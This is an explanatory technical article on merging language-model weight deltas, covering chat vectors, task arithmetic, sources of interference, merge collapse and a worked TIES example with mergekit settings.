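# Combining chat vectors with other weight deltas: TIES, DARE and evolutionary merging

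## Chat vectors and other weight deltas

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and others publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download two related models and add or subtract their weights. Model merging combines the weights of several trained models into one model without further training. A chat vector, often used in such merges, is the weights of a chat model minus those of the pretrained model it was built from. Adding it to another model of the same family transfers much of the chat model's ability to converse, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

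### Where chat models come from

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. Developers train the network on up to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, adjusting its weights to better predict each next token. The resulting model, called a base model, has most of the knowledge that the finished chat model will have, but it continues text instead of answering, so it may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam sheet.

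Continued pretraining extends the same next-token training to new text, usually in a language or field that the original data covered thinly. In *Chat Vector*, the paper that introduced that term, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 13B further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. A model trained only on the new language gets worse at what it could do before, a problem called forgetting, so developers often mix in text that resembles the original data. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama 3.1 8B to Estonian with 35.7 billion tokens, of which only 8.6 billion were Estonian and the rest were English, code, mathematics and instruction-style text.

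Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model to answer prompts. The training set is now much smaller and consists of prompts paired with good responses, about 80,000 pairs in the Chinese project and 766,000 in the Estonian one.

Preference training then makes the model more likely to give responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning trains the model to raise the predicted score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second network and trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Much of a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from fine-tuning and preference training. Preference training is hard to repeat in a new language because it needs comparison data. Dorkin and colleagues had no Estonian preference dataset, so they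 used an English one. Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid this stage, since Meta had already done it for Llama 2-chat.

### Deltas and the chat vector

A weight delta is the weights of a trained model minus the weights of its base model, coordinate by coordinate. If some weight is 0.0310 in the base model and 0.0322 in the trained one, the delta's entry at that position is 0.0012. The delta has exactly as many entries as the model has weights. It takes its name from the training that produced it. Continued pretraining on a new language produces a language delta, training on a field such as medicine a domain delta, and training on a task such as mathematics or code a skill delta. The chat vector is the delta of a chat or instruction-tuned model:

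τ = θ_chat − θ_base

Here θ stands for the full list of a model's weights. Huang and colleagues add this delta to a continued-pretrained model, θ_CP:

θ_new = θ_CP + τ

The second formula looks like one addition, but θ_CP is itself the base model plus a language delta, δ_lang = θ_CP − θ_base. Written out in full, the new model is

θ_new = θ_base + δ_lang + τ

Every chat vector transfer is therefore already a sum of two deltas. The order of addition doesn't matter, so adding the language delta to Llama 2-chat would give the same model. Nobody has trained the combination, because Meta did its preference training on the English model's weights and the Chinese training run was separate.

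There is still reason to expect the sum to work when the deltas are small. Let g be the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the weights. Adding a small delta δ changes that log-probability by about g·δ, and adding two small deltas changes it by about g·δ_lang + g·τ, so each has about the same effect as it would alone. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026), which turns the chat vector's effect into training text, uses this approximation for a single delta, on the grounds that post-training usually changes the weights very little relative to their size.

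The language delta fits less well. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that supervised fine-tuning usually changes weights by no more than 0.002, while changes from continued pretraining can quickly reach around 0.03. The gradient may change over steps that large, in which case the chat vector may not have the same effect at θ_CP as at θ_base.

In practice the sum often has a third term, the weight change from the researchers' own chat training. Huang and colleagues tried adding the chat vector both to the bare continued-pretrained model and to a version they had fine-tuned on Chinese instructions. Dorkin and colleagues trained their Estonian model with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then added the chat vector of Llama 3.1 Instruct, scaled by a factor α. The weights of a model built this way combine Meta's chat training with the researchers' own.

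### Task arithmetic

Adding and subtracting deltas is older than the chat vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the delta of a fine-tuned model a task vector and put a coefficient λ in front of it:

θ_new = θ + λτ

If θ is the base model and λ is 1, this gives back the fine-tuned model exactly. A smaller λ stops part of the way there, and a negative one moves in the opposite direction. Task arithmetic with several deltas is the weighted sum

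θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁δ₁ + λ₂δ₂ + …

with no pruning of any kind. Huang and colleagues' formula is the case with two deltas and both coefficients at 1. Plain averaging of two models with the same base is a case too: half of one plus half of the other equals the base model plus half of each delta. People who "average" a medical model with a chat model are doing task arithmetic with coefficients of 0.5, whether or not they think of it that way.

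Ilharco and colleagues tested the idea mostly on image classifiers. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight tasks such as recognizing traffic signs and satellite photographs. Models made by adding two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models. The best model made by adding all eight kept 91.2%.

Subtraction also worked. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting delta from the original model cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little harm to general language modelling. Subtracting a random vector of the same magnitude had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the delta's direction. The task vectors were also close to orthogonal to one another, except when the tasks were similar, as with the datasets that involve reading digits.

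The method does not determine the coefficient λ, so Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing values on held-out validation data. This is easy for a classifier with labelled images, but it is much less clear what to validate a chat model on, because one coefficient affects fluency, instruction following and refusals together. Huang and colleagues left open which coefficient is best for a chat vector.

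### What people build with it

Developers first used chat vectors to build chat models in new languages, and the Chinese and Estonian projects are typical. The developer has plenty of raw text in the language but little instruction data and no preference data, so they use a chat vector to transfer the missing behaviour from the English chat model.

Medical models have a similar problem. GatorTronLlama, a clinical language model, averages 0.69 on a set of clinical benchmarks but scores only 0.22 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 0.53 on IFEval. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) merges the two models to try to keep the medical knowledge and restore instruction following. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*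 (2026) instead starts the medical training from an instruction-tuned model, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then uses merging to move the result part of the way back toward that starting model. This second merge uses no separate chat vector and repairs chat behaviour that the model had before the medical training.

Other merges are meant to produce an ability that neither parent has. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), from the company Sakana AI, combined a Japanese chat model with models trained for mathematics in English to get a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), gives a similar example, in which a model that codes and a model that speaks Japanese are merged into one that codes in Japanese. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) applies the chat vector recipe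 almost unchanged. It subtracts a pretrained model from a version with reasoning training, multiplies the difference by a coefficient, and adds the result to a Japanese model. Producing a new ability by addition is harder than restoring a lost one, because the mathematics has to work on Japanese input, which the mathematics training never included.

### When deltas can be added

Any two sets of weights with the same shape can be added or subtracted, and no error message appears when the result is nonsense. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failures of plain averaging to unsuitable conditions for merging and to conflicts between the models. The conditions are easier to check in advance than the conflicts.

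The models must have the same architecture, meaning the same number of layers and the same matrix sizes, because otherwise the entries of one delta have no counterparts in the other. A delta from an 8-billion-parameter Llama cannot be added to a 70-billion-parameter one.

Models whose deltas are combined must descend from the same base model, as well as having the same shape. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why identical shape is not enough. If you shuffle the hidden units of a layer and shuffle the connections to the next layer to match, the network still computes the same function. A network with L hidden layers of n units has (n!)^L such equivalent arrangements. Two networks trained from different random starts end up in unrelated arrangements, so adding their weights combines units that have the same position but do different things.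 Models fine-tuned from the same base inherit its arrangement and mostly keep it.

Distance matters as well. For the plain average of two models, Song and Zheng give the bound

loss(average) − mean of the two losses ≤ (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L now measures how sharply the loss surface can curve. Models that stay close to their common ancestor have a small right-hand side. The comfort is limited, since the distance enters squared and continued pretraining moves a model a long way. And if one parent is bad at a task, the mean of the two losses on that task is high to begin with, so an average can satisfy the bound and still be a poor chat model.

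The vocabularies must match too. A model's embedding matrix and output layer each have one row per token in its vocabulary. Developers who adapt a model to a new script often add tokens for it, so these matrices no longer have the same number of rows as the chat model's. Even if the sizes match, row 5,000 might stand for different tokens in the two models.

Huang and colleagues ran into this with Breeze-7B. MediaTek Research had made Breeze by continuing to pretrain Mistral-7B on Traditional Chinese, and its vocabulary was a different size from Mistral's. They took the chat vector from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, left out the embedding and output layers, and added the rest to Breeze with a coefficient of 0.5. The result beat MediaTek's own chat version of Breeze in GPT-4's grading, so a partial chat vector can evidently be enough.

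### mergekit and the changes to the plain sum

Most published merges of language models are made with Arcee's *mergekit*, an open-source toolkit that runs on an ordinary processor or on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. According to *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024), it loads only the matrices it needs for the current step, so even a laptop can merge large models. These low hardware requirements have helped make merging common. Crisostomi estimates that roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, are merges.

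A user of Arcee's *mergekit* writes a short text file that lists the models, the base model, the merge method and its settings. The two most important settings are weight and density. The documentation defines weight as the relative or absolute weighting of a model, which for task arithmetic is the coefficient on the model's delta. It defines density as the fraction of the delta's entries to keep, so a density of 0.2 keeps a fifth of them and sets the rest to zero. The weight setting can differ from layer to layer.

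Another switch, normalize, rescales the weights to sum to 1. When it is on, a language delta and a chat vector that both have weight 1 in the file are added at weight 0.5 each. To reproduce Huang and colleagues' formula, a user lists the continued-pretrained model and the chat model at weight 1 each, names their common ancestor as the base model, and turns normalize off.

mergekit also has an answer to mismatched vocabularies. It can build a joint vocabulary, and where a model lacks a token it fills in the base model's row, or the row of the only model that has the token, or failing both an average. The user can also choose the chat template, the pattern of special markers around each turn of a conversation. A merged model that gets the wrong template may look as if it had lost its chat training.

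TIES, DARE and evolutionary merging all start from the weighted sum and change different parts of it. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the largest entries of each delta, the top 20% in the default recipe. For each weight, it then finds the sign with the larger total magnitude across the deltas and averages only the entries with that sign. Yu and colleagues proposed DARE, which sets a random share p of each delta's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p) to preserve every entry's expected value. The resulting deltas are then combined using either the plain sum or TIES's method of choosing signs. Evolutionary merging can keep the same formula and automate the choice of settings. A program builds many candidate merges, scores each on test problems, and derives the next round of coefficients and densities from the ones that scored best.

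## How deltas interfere when they are added

Two properties of fine-tuning deltas make addition plausible. They are small compared with the weights they change, and they point in nearly unrelated directions.

When the deltas are small, the merged model stays close to the base model, and each delta has about the same effect as it would alone. According to Song and Zheng, models fine-tuned from the same base lie in a single basin of the loss surface, so the weights along a straight line between any two of them have fairly low loss.

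Two deltas are orthogonal if the products of their matching entries sum to zero. The last term then drops out of

‖τ₁ + τ₂‖² = ‖τ₁‖² + ‖τ₂‖² + 2τ₁·τ₂

and neither delta cancels or exaggerates the other overall. The near-orthogonality that Ilharco and colleagues saw in image classifiers also turns up in language models. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports it for specialists trained by reinforcement learning on one benchmark. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) found fairly low similarity between deltas for different languages, even though all of them came from training on the same task.

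This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are close to orthogonal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also points out that Ilharco and colleagues speculated that orthogonality explains why deltas can be added with little interference, but never tested whether it is a condition for this.

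Crisostomi describes a sufficient condition for adding deltas without interference, called locality, in which each delta changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. Chat vector transfer violates locality by design, because the chat vector and the language delta both have to change how the model responds to Chinese questions.

### The cost to the language model

Let L be the continued-pretrained model's next-token loss on text in its new language. Adding c times the chat vector τ changes this loss by approximately

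ΔL ≈ c·gᵀτ + (c²/2)·τᵀHτ

where g is the gradient of L at θ_CP and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. If training stopped near a minimum, g is close to zero and only the second term remains:

ΔL ≈ (c²/2)·τᵀHτ

H has a set of perpendicular directions eᵢ, each with a curvature hᵢ, and τᵀHτ is the sum of hᵢ(τ·eᵢ)². A short step in a sharply curved direction can therefore add more to this sum than a long step in a flat one. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) applies the same expansion layer by layer. It notes that a sharply curved layer that post-training barely changed is safe to merge, while a moderately curved layer with a large delta may do more damage.

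Halving the coefficient c cuts this harm to a quarter. The benefit shrinks more slowly because the model is far from a minimum of the loss on chat data, so for small c the improvement there is roughly proportional to c. If the benefit is bc and the harm is (a/2)c², the best coefficient is b/a, which may well be below 1.

The expansion also shows why orthogonal deltas can interfere. For two deltas the quadratic term is

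½(τ₁ + τ₂)ᵀH(τ₁ + τ₂) = ½τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + τ₁ᵀHτ₂

τ₁ᵀHτ₂ can be nonzero even when τ₁ and τ₂ are orthogonal. For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and the loss ½(x + y)². Starting from x = y = 0, increasing either weight by 1 increases the loss by ½. These two changes are orthogonal, but making both increases the loss by 2, twice the sum of the separate increases.

The approximation is unreliable if the gradient is not close to zero, which can happen because developers often stop continued pretraining when the data or the budget runs out. The linear term then dominates at small c, and it can have either sign. The expansion also treats the curvature as constant over the whole step, which is doubtful for large deltas. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged the mathematics and code versions of Qwen2.5-7B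 with each delta at no more than half strength. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 8.6 to about 460,000, and no expansion around the starting point is informative that far from it.

Another problem is that L averages over many tokens, but a behaviour can depend on a single one. If a model always picks its most probable token, a slight change in probabilities can switch the first word of an answer from Chinese to English, and the rest of the answer will probably be in English too.

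### Signs, small changes and unequal sizes

If training on Chinese raised a weight by 0.0030 and chat training lowered it by 0.0028, adding the deltas raises it by only 0.0002, and both changes are nearly lost. Yadav and colleagues found such sign conflicts even between two models, and even after keeping only the largest 20% of each delta's entries. The share of weights in conflict grew with the number of models. To test how much signs matter, they flipped signs at random within single deltas. Performance fell steadily as they flipped more of the largest 20–30% of entries, but flipping the rest made little difference.

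The many small entries cause a different problem. They do little for their own task, but a merge still includes them. In an average, they dilute the useful changes, so an entry of 0.0050 in one delta and near zero in four others becomes about 0.0010. In a plain sum, the useful entry keeps its size, but the small ones accumulate across deltas and change the model without helping any task. This fits the results of Yadav and colleagues. With two tasks, task arithmetic lost almost no performance and plain averaging lost about 10%, and every method got worse as they added tasks.

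Deltas can also differ greatly in length. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) prove that if τ₁ and τ₂ are orthogonal and τ₁ is r times as long as τ₂, the cosine between their sum and τ₁ is r/√(1 + r²). If τ₁ is a sixth as long as τ₂, the sum has a cosine of 0.99 with τ₂ and only 0.16 with τ₁. They tested the effect on eight image classifiers by training one of them with a learning rate ten times higher, which made its delta five to seven times longer. Average accuracy after merging fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES.

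A plain sum still contains all of the shorter delta, whose effect stays intact as long as effects are linear, so the proof alone doesn't explain the damage. The damage more likely occurs because the long delta leaves the region where effects are linear, and because a shared coefficient low enough for the long delta leaves too little of the short one. This problem is to be expected when combining language deltas with chat vectors, since continued pretraining moves the weights much further than chat tuning does.

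### Clashing internal representations

Deltas can interfere without changing any of the same weights. Consider two consecutive layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and ignore the nonlinearity between them. One delta changes only the first layer, by A, and the other changes only the second, by B. For an input x, the merged network computes

(W₂ + B)(W₁ + A)x = W₂W₁x + W₂Ax + BW₁x + BAx

The two middle terms are the separate effects of the deltas, and the last term appears only in the merged model. B was trained on the activations W₁x, but in the merged model it receives (W₁ + A)x. Comparing the signs or magnitudes of the two deltas at each weight cannot detect this interaction.

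Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured such interactions in the model's outputs. They trained small adapters for mathematics, code, safety and other tasks on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and combined pairs of deltas at coefficients up to 1.2. For each combination, they predicted the next-token scores by adding each delta's separate effect, then compared the prediction with the merged model's actual scores. Their interaction ratio divides the discrepancy by the merged model's distance from the base model.

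On Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding a random direction of equal length to a code delta gave a ratio between 0.1% and 0.5%. On code prompts, combining the code delta with a mathematics delta gave 2.5%, and combining it with a safety delta gave 8.5%. Two code deltas from different training runs gave 9.3%, although the researchers had predicted a value near the floor. Related deltas seem to interact more, which fits the quadratic picture because they are more likely to share steep directions.

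The interaction also depended heavily on the prompt. It was 6.0 points higher for code plus safety than for code plus mathematics on code prompts, but only 0.1 points higher on mathematics prompts. On a separate set of public code prompts, the gap was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts in the instruction template used in training, and was 12.5 in a chat template not used in training. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because the training template greatly increases the movement from the base model, which is the ratio's denominator. Even so, people who test a merged chat model only in its usual template may miss interference that appears in other templates.

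### The chat vector paper: one coefficient, two behaviours

The clearest example of interference involving a chat vector is still in the original paper. In 2023 Huang and colleagues added Llama 2's chat vector to Chinese-LLaMA-13B, a public model with continued pretraining in Chinese, and to a version of it fine-tuned on Chinese instructions. They translated the Vicuna benchmark's 80 varied questions into Chinese and had GPT-4 grade the answers out of 10, with its own answers counting as 10. They also ran 1,400 Chinese safety prompts and used a language detector to check which language the models answered in.

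| Chinese-LLaMA-13B with | Vicuna score | Vicuna answers in Chinese | Safety answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| full chat vector | 7.07 | 65.0% | 20.9% |
| half chat vector | 4.61 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Chinese fine-tuning only | 7.58 | 100% | 100% |
| Chinese fine-tuning + full chat vector | 7.86 | 66.3% | 48.1% |
| Chinese fine-tuning + half chat vector | 7.89 | 100% | 100% |

With the full chat vector, the model follows instructions reasonably well but answers about four in five safety prompts in a language other than Chinese, mostly English. Meta's chat training was overwhelmingly in English, so the delta probably adds a tendency to answer in English along with instruction following. Halving the vector restores Chinese answers, but it loses much of the instruction following and makes unsafe answers far more common. A single coefficient scales the whole delta, so it can't weaken the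 tendency towards English without also weakening instruction following. Huang and colleagues tried only these two values, and one in between may have been a better compromise.

These models always chose the most probable token, so a modest shift in probabilities was enough to switch whole answers, and the jump from 20.9% to 99.9% doesn't imply an abrupt underlying change. The problem is also hard to see in the Vicuna score, which seemed respectable at 7.07 even though the model answered a third of the questions in the wrong language.

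Adding the Chinese fine-tuning delta avoids this trade-off. The delta also teaches instruction following, so halving the chat vector weakens that ability only slightly. The interference remains, because at full strength the chat vector still makes the model give more than half of its safety answers in a language other than Chinese. The gain in score over fine-tuning alone is also modest, at 0.31 points without a system prompt and 0.55 with one, on 80 questions scored by one automatic grader.

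The right coefficient differs from model to model. Huang and colleagues' own Traditional Chinese model answered 62.6% of safety prompts in Chinese with the full chat vector and no fine-tuning. With both fine-tuning and the full vector, it answered all of them in Chinese. Its Vicuna score was then 7.37, compared with 6.13 for fine-tuning alone. A Korean 7B model with the full vector answered every Vicuna question in Korean.

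Experiments on smaller 7B models tested how much the chat vector damages what a model has already learned. A model fine-tuned on Chinese scored only 1.64 on the English version of the benchmark, while the chat vector version scored 7.04, close to Llama 2-chat's 7.91. The chat vector version also did slightly better than the fine-tuned model in Chinese. The evidence on factual knowledge is weak. Accuracy on a Chinese exam benchmark went from 25.9% to 26.9% after the vector was added, but guessing among four options gives 25%, so there was hardly any measurable knowledge to lose.

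### Merges that collapse

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, asked whether bad merges come from the method or the tasks. They fine-tuned eight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and T5 families separately on each of eight language classification tasks, then merged each model's eight experts with five methods: plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP (which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line). The merged models lost on average between 13% and 34% of the experts' accuracy with every method except DARE, with which they lost up to 66%.

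The losses were mainly on particular tasks. In an analysis of variance, the effect of the task was highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), while the effect of the merging method was not significant (p = 0.575). The worst losses were on WNLI, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on it dropped from 78.9% to between 17% and 44%, depending on the method, though the test has only 71 questions. On QQP, a test of recognizing whether two questions mean the same thing, the model's accuracy fell from 88.0% to the same 63.2% under all five methods. About that share of the pairs in the test set don't match, so the merged models were probably giving the same answer every time. Most merges also did badly on MRPC, a paraphrase task.

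Cao and colleagues then merged all 28 pairs of Qwen2.5-3B experts and tested what predicted the losses. None of the four measures of conflict between weights, including the rate of opposite signs and cosine similarity, correlated significantly with the losses for any method. The distance between the experts' last-layer activations on the same inputs did correlate with them for every method except DARE, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.006. The experts for WNLI and QQP, the tasks with the worst losses, had activations far from those of most other experts. In a separate group of eight Mistral-7B adapters, replacing the most distant one cut the worst loss from 71% to below 20%.

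They propose that merged models collapse because the experts' representations are incompatible, so no single model can stay close to all of them. If two experts' activations are a distance Δ apart, any merged model is at least Δ/2 from one of them, so its squared distance to that expert is at least Δ²/4. This lower bound follows from simple geometry and holds for any merging method. They also prove that some weighted average of the experts keeps this squared distance below d/(2(d+1))·Δ², where d is the number of activation dimensions. That proof is less convincing because it assumes that every weighted average of the experts has low training loss, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse. The correlation doesn't establish the cause either, since an expert that changed a great deal in training would have both more distant activations and more learned behavior to lose.

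Lee and colleagues later found that weights can be used to predict destructive merges after all, provided the measure keeps the absolute size of the deltas. To compute their score, they take the variance of the deltas at each weight, which is ((a − b)/2)² for two deltas with entries a and b. They average this over the weights, divide by the number of models, take the square root and multiply by the merge coefficient. Across 22 merges from four model families, a threshold on this score flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. They predicted the outcomes of 14 merges, 13 of them among these 22, before testing the merged models. Twelve predictions were right, including one for a pair that they had pushed over the threshold with more continued pretraining.

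Higher measured sign conflict went with less damage. A merge of eight lightly fine-tuned models had the most sign cancellation and was harmless, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder merged with its own instruction-tuned version had almost none and fell from the base model's 68.1 to 39.3. This was one of the two destructive merges that the score missed. The two deltas are probably so similar that the merge amounts to applying part of one very large delta, which breaks the model even without conflict between the deltas.

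The harmless merges provide little evidence about chat vectors at full strength. Lee and colleagues average the deltas and halve the result when there are two models, so each delta enters at a quarter of its length or less. At coefficients of 1, the quadratic penalty would be at least 16 times higher. A merge also counts as harmless if the merged model stays near or above the base model, even though it may have gained little from either parent. Their repair method, PRISM, has a similar limitation. On the mathematics and code merge, it scored 67.8, against 68.0 for the unmerged base model, and its update was 2.2% as long as the plain average. The plain average scored 68.1 when shrunk to that length, although PRISM did better on coding tests.

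### Training experts not to interfere

Some researchers change the experts before merging them. Crisostomi describes fine-tuning that keeps the model linear in its weights, which improved the accuracy of merged image classifiers by up to 5 points. Yoshida and colleagues shrink an oversized delta, then train the resulting model to reproduce the original expert's outputs. In their experiment with one such delta, the TIES score recovered from 59.1% to 73.1%. *AdaRank* (2025) leaves the experts unchanged but splits their deltas into components and selects among them, having found that some of the components most useful to their own task raise the combined loss on all tasks.

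Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not to Interfere*, train directly for locality. They continue training a finished expert's delta with two losses. The first trains the adapted model to match the original expert's output probabilities on inputs from the expert's own task, and the second trains it to match the base model's output probabilities on inputs from the other tasks. Neither loss requires labelled answers.

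The first test used eight image classifiers. The expert at reading house numbers scored 97.6% alone. Adding the other seven deltas in full cut its score to 41.0%, while adding adapted versions of them cut it only to 94.9%. The expert's own weights were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the other seven deltas.

The language-model experiments used five public experts built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instruction following, code, mathematics, safety and multilingual reasoning. Each was adapted for 500 steps before merging. Without adaptation, merging hurt instruction following most. On IFEval, the specialist scored 60.8, the plain task-arithmetic merge 48.8, and the merge of adapted experts 55.1. Adaptation also raised the score of TIES from 44.4 to 54.6 and that of AdaMerging, which tunes its coefficients to make the model's predictions more confident, from 18.1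 to 60.1. Across all five tests, the best merge averaged 66.0 without adaptation and 68.9 with it, compared with 66.5 for the specialists. On Gemma-2-9B, the best average rose only from 71.3 to 72.1.

To achieve these gains, the method needs sample inputs from every task in the merge. In the main experiments, Ramesh and colleagues used the benchmarks' own test inputs, without the answers. For the image classifiers, inputs from the training and validation sets worked about as well.

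Applying this to a chat vector would be awkward. The five language experts start from a model that can already chat, so it makes sense to train them to preserve that model's behaviour on other tasks. A chat vector, however, starts from a base model that cannot chat. Training the vector to leave that model's output unchanged on Chinese text might stop the model from switching to English, but if the text included questions, it would also train away the ability to answer them.

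## TIES: trimming small changes and resolving sign conflicts

TIES-Merging addresses two of the problems above: small entries that dilute useful changes and opposite signs that cancel them. It is named after its steps, which are trim, elect sign and merge. These steps use only the deltas, so the method needs no data or further training.

### The three steps

TIES merges N deltas τ₁, …, τ_N, all measured from the same base model. Trimming keeps the fraction k of entries with the largest magnitudes in each delta τᵢ and sets the rest to zero, which gives the trimmed delta τ̂ᵢ. Each delta has its own threshold, so a chat vector made of small changes keeps as many entries as a language delta made of large ones.

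The case for trimming is that most of the changes fine-tuning makes are redundant. In 2023 Yadav and colleagues took models fine-tuned on single tasks and reset all but the largest 20% of the changes to zero, and the models did about as well as before. If the entries followed a normal distribution, the largest 20% would hold about 65% of the delta's squared length, so trimming removes less than it seems to. But a language delta from billions of tokens of raw text may be much less redundant than these deltas from labelled tasks.

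The election then picks one sign for each weight p:

γᵖ = sgn(τ̂₁ᵖ + τ̂₂ᵖ + … + τ̂_Nᵖ)

The elected sign is positive if the positive entries have a larger total magnitude than the negative ones, however many there are on each side. A single entry of 0.004 outweighs entries of −0.001 and −0.002. Yadav and colleagues also tested TIES with signs taken from a model trained on all the tasks together, and it came close to that model's own performance. Using the right signs therefore helps a lot, but the election only estimates them.

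Finally, merging averages the entries that have the elected sign. If Aᵖ is the set of deltas whose trimmed entry at p has the sign γᵖ, then

τ_mergedᵖ = (1/|Aᵖ|) · Σ τ̂ᵢᵖ, summed over the deltas i in Aᵖ

θ_merged = θ_base + λ·τ_merged

Trimmed entries are zero and have no sign, so TIES leaves them out of the average. A large entry that survives in only one delta therefore keeps its full size instead of being diluted by zeros.

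The usual settings are k = 0.2 and λ = 1 when there is no validation data to tune them on. In 2023, TIES did better than plain averaging, task arithmetic and two other, more elaborate methods on T5 language models and image classifiers. But *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) found hardly any difference between methods for large instruction-tuned models.

### A language delta and a chat vector, worked by hand

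In this example, the model has five weights, TIES keeps three entries of each delta, and λ is 1. The language delta is about ten times as large as the chat vector, roughly the ratio that Yu and colleagues' figures for continued pretraining and fine-tuning suggest.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language delta | 0.030 | −0.020 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
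| Chat vector | −0.0020 | −0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Language delta, trimmed | 0.030 | −0.020 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat vector, trimmed | −0.0020 | −0.0010 | 0 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| TIES | 0.030 | −0.0105 | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 0.028 | −0.021 | 0.0151 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 |

At weight 1 the two entries have opposite signs. The language entry is larger in magnitude, so the elected sign is positive and TIES discards the chat entry. At weight 2 the signs match, so TIES averages −0.020 and −0.0010. At weights 3 and 4 only one entry remains after trimming, and TIES uses it unchanged. At weight 5 trimming removed both entries.

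With only two deltas, sign election always keeps the larger of two conflicting entries. When one delta comes from continued pretraining, the larger entry will nearly always be the language entry, so sign election in effect deletes the chat vector wherever it opposes a part of the language delta that survived trimming. This probably doesn't help. In the plain sum, a chat entry of −0.0020 only reduces a language entry of 0.030 to 0.028. And as long as effects are roughly linear, the chat entry has the same effect whether it is added to 0 or to 0.030, so deleting it weakens the chat vector as much as if there had been no conflict. Sign election makes most sense when the opposing entries are of similar size and would otherwise cancel out.

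Averaging also nearly halves a large entry when a small one has the same sign. At weight 2, the language delta is −0.020 and the chat vector is −0.0010, so the merged change is only −0.0105. If the chat entry had been +0.0010, TIES would have excluded it from the average and kept the full −0.020. Raising λ doesn't fix this, because λ = 2 would bring the change at weight 2 to −0.021 but double the changes at weights 1 and 3 to 0.060 and 0.030.

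Both effects are rarer at the usual density than in this example. If two deltas each keep 20% of their entries and the positions are unrelated, only 4% of the weights have a surviving entry from both, so trimming changes far more of the result than the sign election does. With eight deltas, about half of all weights have at least two surviving entries, which is the situation TIES was designed for. The 4% is probably too low for real pairs, since large changes may well concentrate in the same layers.

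### Where implementations differ

Two implementations of TIES can produce quite different models from the same deltas. The most important difference is how they combine the agreeing entries. FusionBench, an open-source merging library, sums them by default and offers the mean and the maximum as alternatives. On the example above, the sum gives (0.030, −0.021, 0.015, 0.0015, 0), so the change at weight 2 is no longer halved.

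A sum grows with the number of deltas that agree, so it needs a smaller λ than an average does. In FusionBench's tests on CLIP and Flan-T5 models, average performance peaked at around λ = 0.3 for both TIES and task arithmetic, and at high enough values the merged models did worse than the pretrained one. FusionBench's configuration template sets λ to 0.5 and keeps half of the entries. These values of λ aren't directly comparable with the original recipe's λ = 1, which applies to an average.

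In Arcee's *mergekit*, the choice depends on the normalize switch. With normalize on, the program divides each merged entry by the total weight of the deltas that contribute to it. If the weights are equal, this gives the average over agreeing models. IBM's *MergeKit wrapper*, a tutorial that includes a TIES merge of models built on Llama 2 13B, uses this setting. With normalize off, the program only adds up the weighted entries, which gives the sum if each weight is 1, or an average over all models, whether or not they agree, if each weight is 0.5. In the example, this average is (0.015, −0.0105, 0.0075, 0.00075, 0), which halves nearly every entry.

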